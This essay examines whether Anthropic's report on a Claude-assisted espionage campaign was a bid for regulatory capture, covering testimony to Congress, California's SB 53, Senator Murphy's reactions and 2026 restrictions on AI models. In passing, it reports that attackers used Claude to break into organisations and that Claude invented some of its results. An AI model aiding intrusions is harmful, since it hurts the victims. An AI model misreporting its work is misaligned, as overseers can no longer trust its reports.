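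Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they are a poor guide to what most hackers do with Claude. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so this sample is not fully representative either. Well over half of the users had sought help writing malware. Only 54, or 6.5 per cent, had used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network, as GTG-1002 did.

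## Was it a bid for regulatory capture?

LeCun's charge is true only if Anthropic published its report at least partly to shape regulation, the rules it wanted favour Anthropic, and those rules harm the companies that release open-weight models. Anthropic does try to shape regulation, and it cited the espionage case in Congress within three weeks of publishing the report. It is harder to show that its proposals favour Anthropic or hurt open models, and the best evidence for either comes from what the company wanted done about China.

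### Sacks's accusation and Amodei's replies

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made the same charge a month before the report. On 14 October 2025, he replied on X to a post by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

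Dario Amodei answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), saying that Anthropic preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because it offered no federal rules in their place, and the Senate had rejected it 99 to 1. The company had then backed a California bill, SB 53, because it thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Amodei added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

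That is a good answer about start-ups that build on Claude. It doesn't cover start-ups that train competing models, or businesses that would download an open model instead of paying Anthropic, which are the ones LeCun worries about.

A better point in Anthropic's favour is that it was the only major AI lab to back SB 53 (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). If the bill protected big labs from small competitors, the other big labs should have wanted it too. Anthropic could still have hoped for an advantage over those other labs, but that is a different theory from LeCun's.

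Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, after leaving his White House job. The investor Gavin Baker had criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Amodei answered Baker on X. He said that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed down frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. He wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. Sacks responded that "a DMV for AI" (the DMV licenses American drivers) would hold up models for approval and handicap the United States against China. Fortune quotes him as saying that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's side considers it "too powerful to centralize".

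Amodei's phrase about leaving room is vague, and a rule based on his own warnings about open-weight models might leave very little room. But regulation normally gives large firms some advantage as a side effect. Jeremy Kahn, who wrote the Fortune article, pointed out that restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, and that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

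### What Anthropic asked Congress for

Anthropic's report did not ask for a law, but its staff used the case to support policy requests at two hearings in December 2025.

At the House hearing on 17 December, Logan Graham asked Congress to give permanent legal authority to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests Claude models before release under a voluntary agreement. He also asked for better threat-sharing between AI companies and the government, help in getting AI tools to defenders, and continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. His prepared statement supported "light-touch" transparency standards for the largest developers.

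Graham did not ask for restrictions on open-weight models in his statement or his answers, including the written one he sent afterwards. He mentioned open-source software only as something the attackers had used. When Seth Magaziner asked the witnesses what regulation would ensure adequate guardrails on commercial AI, only Google's Royal Hansen replied, and he described a voluntary framework. Graham's silence doesn't prove much, because Magaziner's time was nearly up, but a company that wanted strict rules could easily have used the question to press for them.

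The item on Graham's list that most obviously served Anthropic's commercial interests was equipping defenders, because Anthropic sells the tools they would use. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic had already deployed its models with many of the world's largest cybersecurity companies. Wanting to sell more Claude subscriptions is a motive for publicising AI attacks, but it isn't regulatory capture.

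One of Graham's arguments could easily be used against open models. He said Anthropic could detect the hackers because they had to use its systems. A company cannot watch what people do with a model they have downloaded. Graham used the point only to defend chip controls, arguing that without them China would build models as good as Claude and "we simply won't see the attacks coming".

The testimony that best supports LeCun is the one Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, gave to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) presented the espionage campaign as evidence that the dangers of competition with China were no longer speculative. He recommended tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines. He also asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting Chinese-headquartered companies' access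 to frontier models across the AI sector. Anthropic had already given up revenue by adopting such a restriction in September 2025, so he was suggesting that its American competitors do the same.

Chhabra also proposed voluntary international standards for "trusted AI", which would draw attention to the risks of Chinese models. He said a "natural outcome" would be a stronger preference for "transparent American AI models" in allied markets. He came close to saying openly that the policy would help companies like Anthropic win customers.

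These proposals would probably hurt open-weight AI, because Chinese labs release many of the leading open models and need chips to train them. But they would hurt closed Chinese models just as much, and would help American companies that release open weights. Anthropic was far from the only supporter of chip controls. At the House hearing, Magaziner and Shri Thanedar, another Democrat, both attacked Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Amodei had argued for the controls in October, so the espionage case gave Anthropic a new argument for a position it already held.

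### What California's SB 53 requires

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, before it detected the espionage campaign. The bill became law on 29 September, more than six weeks before the report came out. The report therefore cannot have helped pass the bill, but it could have helped defend the law, since federal politicians were still debating whether to override state AI laws.

The law covers only developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. How much a developer must do depends on whether it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The table is based on the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

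| Duty of a frontier developer | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
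| Get permission before releasing a model or its weights | No | No |

Amodei slightly overstated the exemption when he said the law applied only to the very largest companies. Smaller companies that train frontier models still have some light duties. Amodei also said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. So the company did help shape the law, but the part it takes credit for reduces the burden on smaller competitors.

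SB 53 does not restrict the release of weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes letting other people modify or copy it, so a company that publishes weights must make the same disclosures as one that sells access. Large developers must describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, which implies that they may release others. The decision is the developer's, but the law could put some indirect pressure on open releases, because a large developer must describe how it reduces catastrophic risks, and it cannot monitor or ban users who have downloaded its model.

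The costs are also small. An analysis for the California Assembly lists amendments that weakened the bill, including a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $7 billion a year in October 2025, or $1 million about every 75 minutes. A company just above the revenue threshold would take in that much in less than 18 hours. Such a law seems unlikely to drive anyone out of the market.

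Anthropic did have something to gain from California's AI safety law. It said that the law would "formalize practices" it already followed and create a "level playing field" by making disclosure compulsory. It argued that without the law, competition might tempt labs to disclose less. Its support could reflect both a sincere worry about safety and a wish to make competitors bear costs that Anthropic already bore. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, which suggests that compliance was fairly easy for it. Anthropic had also wanted the law to require more detail about safety tests and let regulators update the rules.

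The espionage campaign is a weak argument for SB 53, the law Anthropic had endorsed, because the company would almost certainly not have had to report it under that law. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision and could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In Anthropic's account, people approved the break-ins, and nobody has reported harm on that scale.

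### The argument from motive

Anthropic benefits from being seen as the careful AI company, and a report about catching Chinese spies helps with that while advertising Claude's abilities. But Anthropic also disclosed in it that hackers had used Claude to break into several organisations, and that Claude had invented some of its results. Those admissions would be odd in propaganda, especially propaganda against open models, since the attackers used a closed one.

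The embarrassment doesn't show that the report was accurate, though. Anthropic may have expected the story to come out anyway and preferred to tell it first, presenting itself as the company that stopped the attack.

LeCun had interests too. His employer at the time, Meta, released open-weight models, and his next company, AMI Labs, also favours open source. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that AMI raised €1 billion to develop "world models", which predict the consequences of actions and are an alternative to language models like Claude. If Anthropic's interest in regulation were enough to make its report dubious, LeCun's interests would make his criticism dubious too. Both sets of interests are good reasons to check the claims against other evidence.

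It is also too easy to find a financial motive for whatever an AI company says. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, September 2026) suggested from the political left that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money, rather than safety. LeCun had accused the industry of spreading fear to get rid of competitors. Both explanations are possible, but neither follows from the companies having money at stake.

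### Whether Murphy was played

Murphy had distrusted AI companies and called for regulation well before November 2025. An aide told Axios (2025) that the companies and investors Murphy met in Silicon Valley that March had a clear message that beating China was worth any sacrifice. He came away sceptical. If the industry was trying to manipulate him, it was mostly pushing him away from regulation.

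Murphy remained just as hostile to AI companies after the espionage report. In February 2026 he told the Munich Security Conference that AI corporations were trying to consolidate their power over government and society, according to *Murphy In Munich On AI*, from his office. He also joined Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii in introducing the GUARDRAILS Act. The bill would block Trump's December 2025 executive order, which sought to stop states from regulating AI, partly by withholding federal funds. In a press release from his office, Murphy accused Trump of protecting the profits of "billionaire buddies in the AI industry". He listed job losses, harmful chatbots, higher utility bills and loneliness as dangers in the release, but did not mention cyberattacks.

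The bill would help Anthropic in one respect, by protecting laws like SB 53 from the order. But it would equally protect state laws that Anthropic dislikes, and it doesn't offer the kind of federal standard Amodei wants. It seems to reflect a senator's distrust of the whole industry more than Anthropic's preferences.

Murphy seems to react quickly to alarming news from Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". By the next afternoon Murphy was saying that AI companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He was not alone. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that lawmakers were calling for new rules. Even Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually stresses the race with China, said guardrails were needed.

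Murphy made no exception for Anthropic, which counts against the theory that the company was using him. LeCun may have been right that Murphy took the November report on trust, but Murphy's later proposals did not follow Anthropic's list.

### What happened to closed and open models in 2026

The American government's most forceful action against an AI model in the first half of 2026 targeted Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department allowed them back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government had in practice begun to license AI models.

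Researchers at Amazon had flagged a security problem with Fable 5. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the White House seemed alarmed by the model's ability to show how to exploit a software flaw. More than 40 security specialists signed a letter he organised against the restriction. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, they argued that defenders needed this ability and that other models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, also had it.

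Anthropic could not sell its best products for nearly three weeks while competitors kept selling theirs, which would not normally happen to a company that had captured its regulators. It could still have tried to capture them and failed, and its own warnings about dangerous AI may have made the restriction easier to justify. Open models turned out to have some protection against such restrictions, because a government cannot recall copies of them as it can order a company to switch off a closed model.

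LeCun opposed the restriction, even though it hurt a company he had accused of wanting to restrict others. Speaking in Paris that month, he compared it to banning the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." He also said that keeping American models closed was a fundamental flaw. His objection makes it more believable that he cares about access to AI in general, and was not just defending Meta's products when he replied to Murphy.

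Open models also kept improving. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but its predecessor had scored only 33 per cent.

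A year after LeCun's warning, nobody had regulated open models out of existence, and Moonshot, one of their leading developers, had taken a safety precaution while still releasing its new model openly. But Moonshot is a Chinese company, so its release is weak evidence about whether American rules might discourage an American company from releasing open models. The precaution was also modest, since the new model was still far better at hacking than the old one, and people who download it can try to train the missing skills back in.
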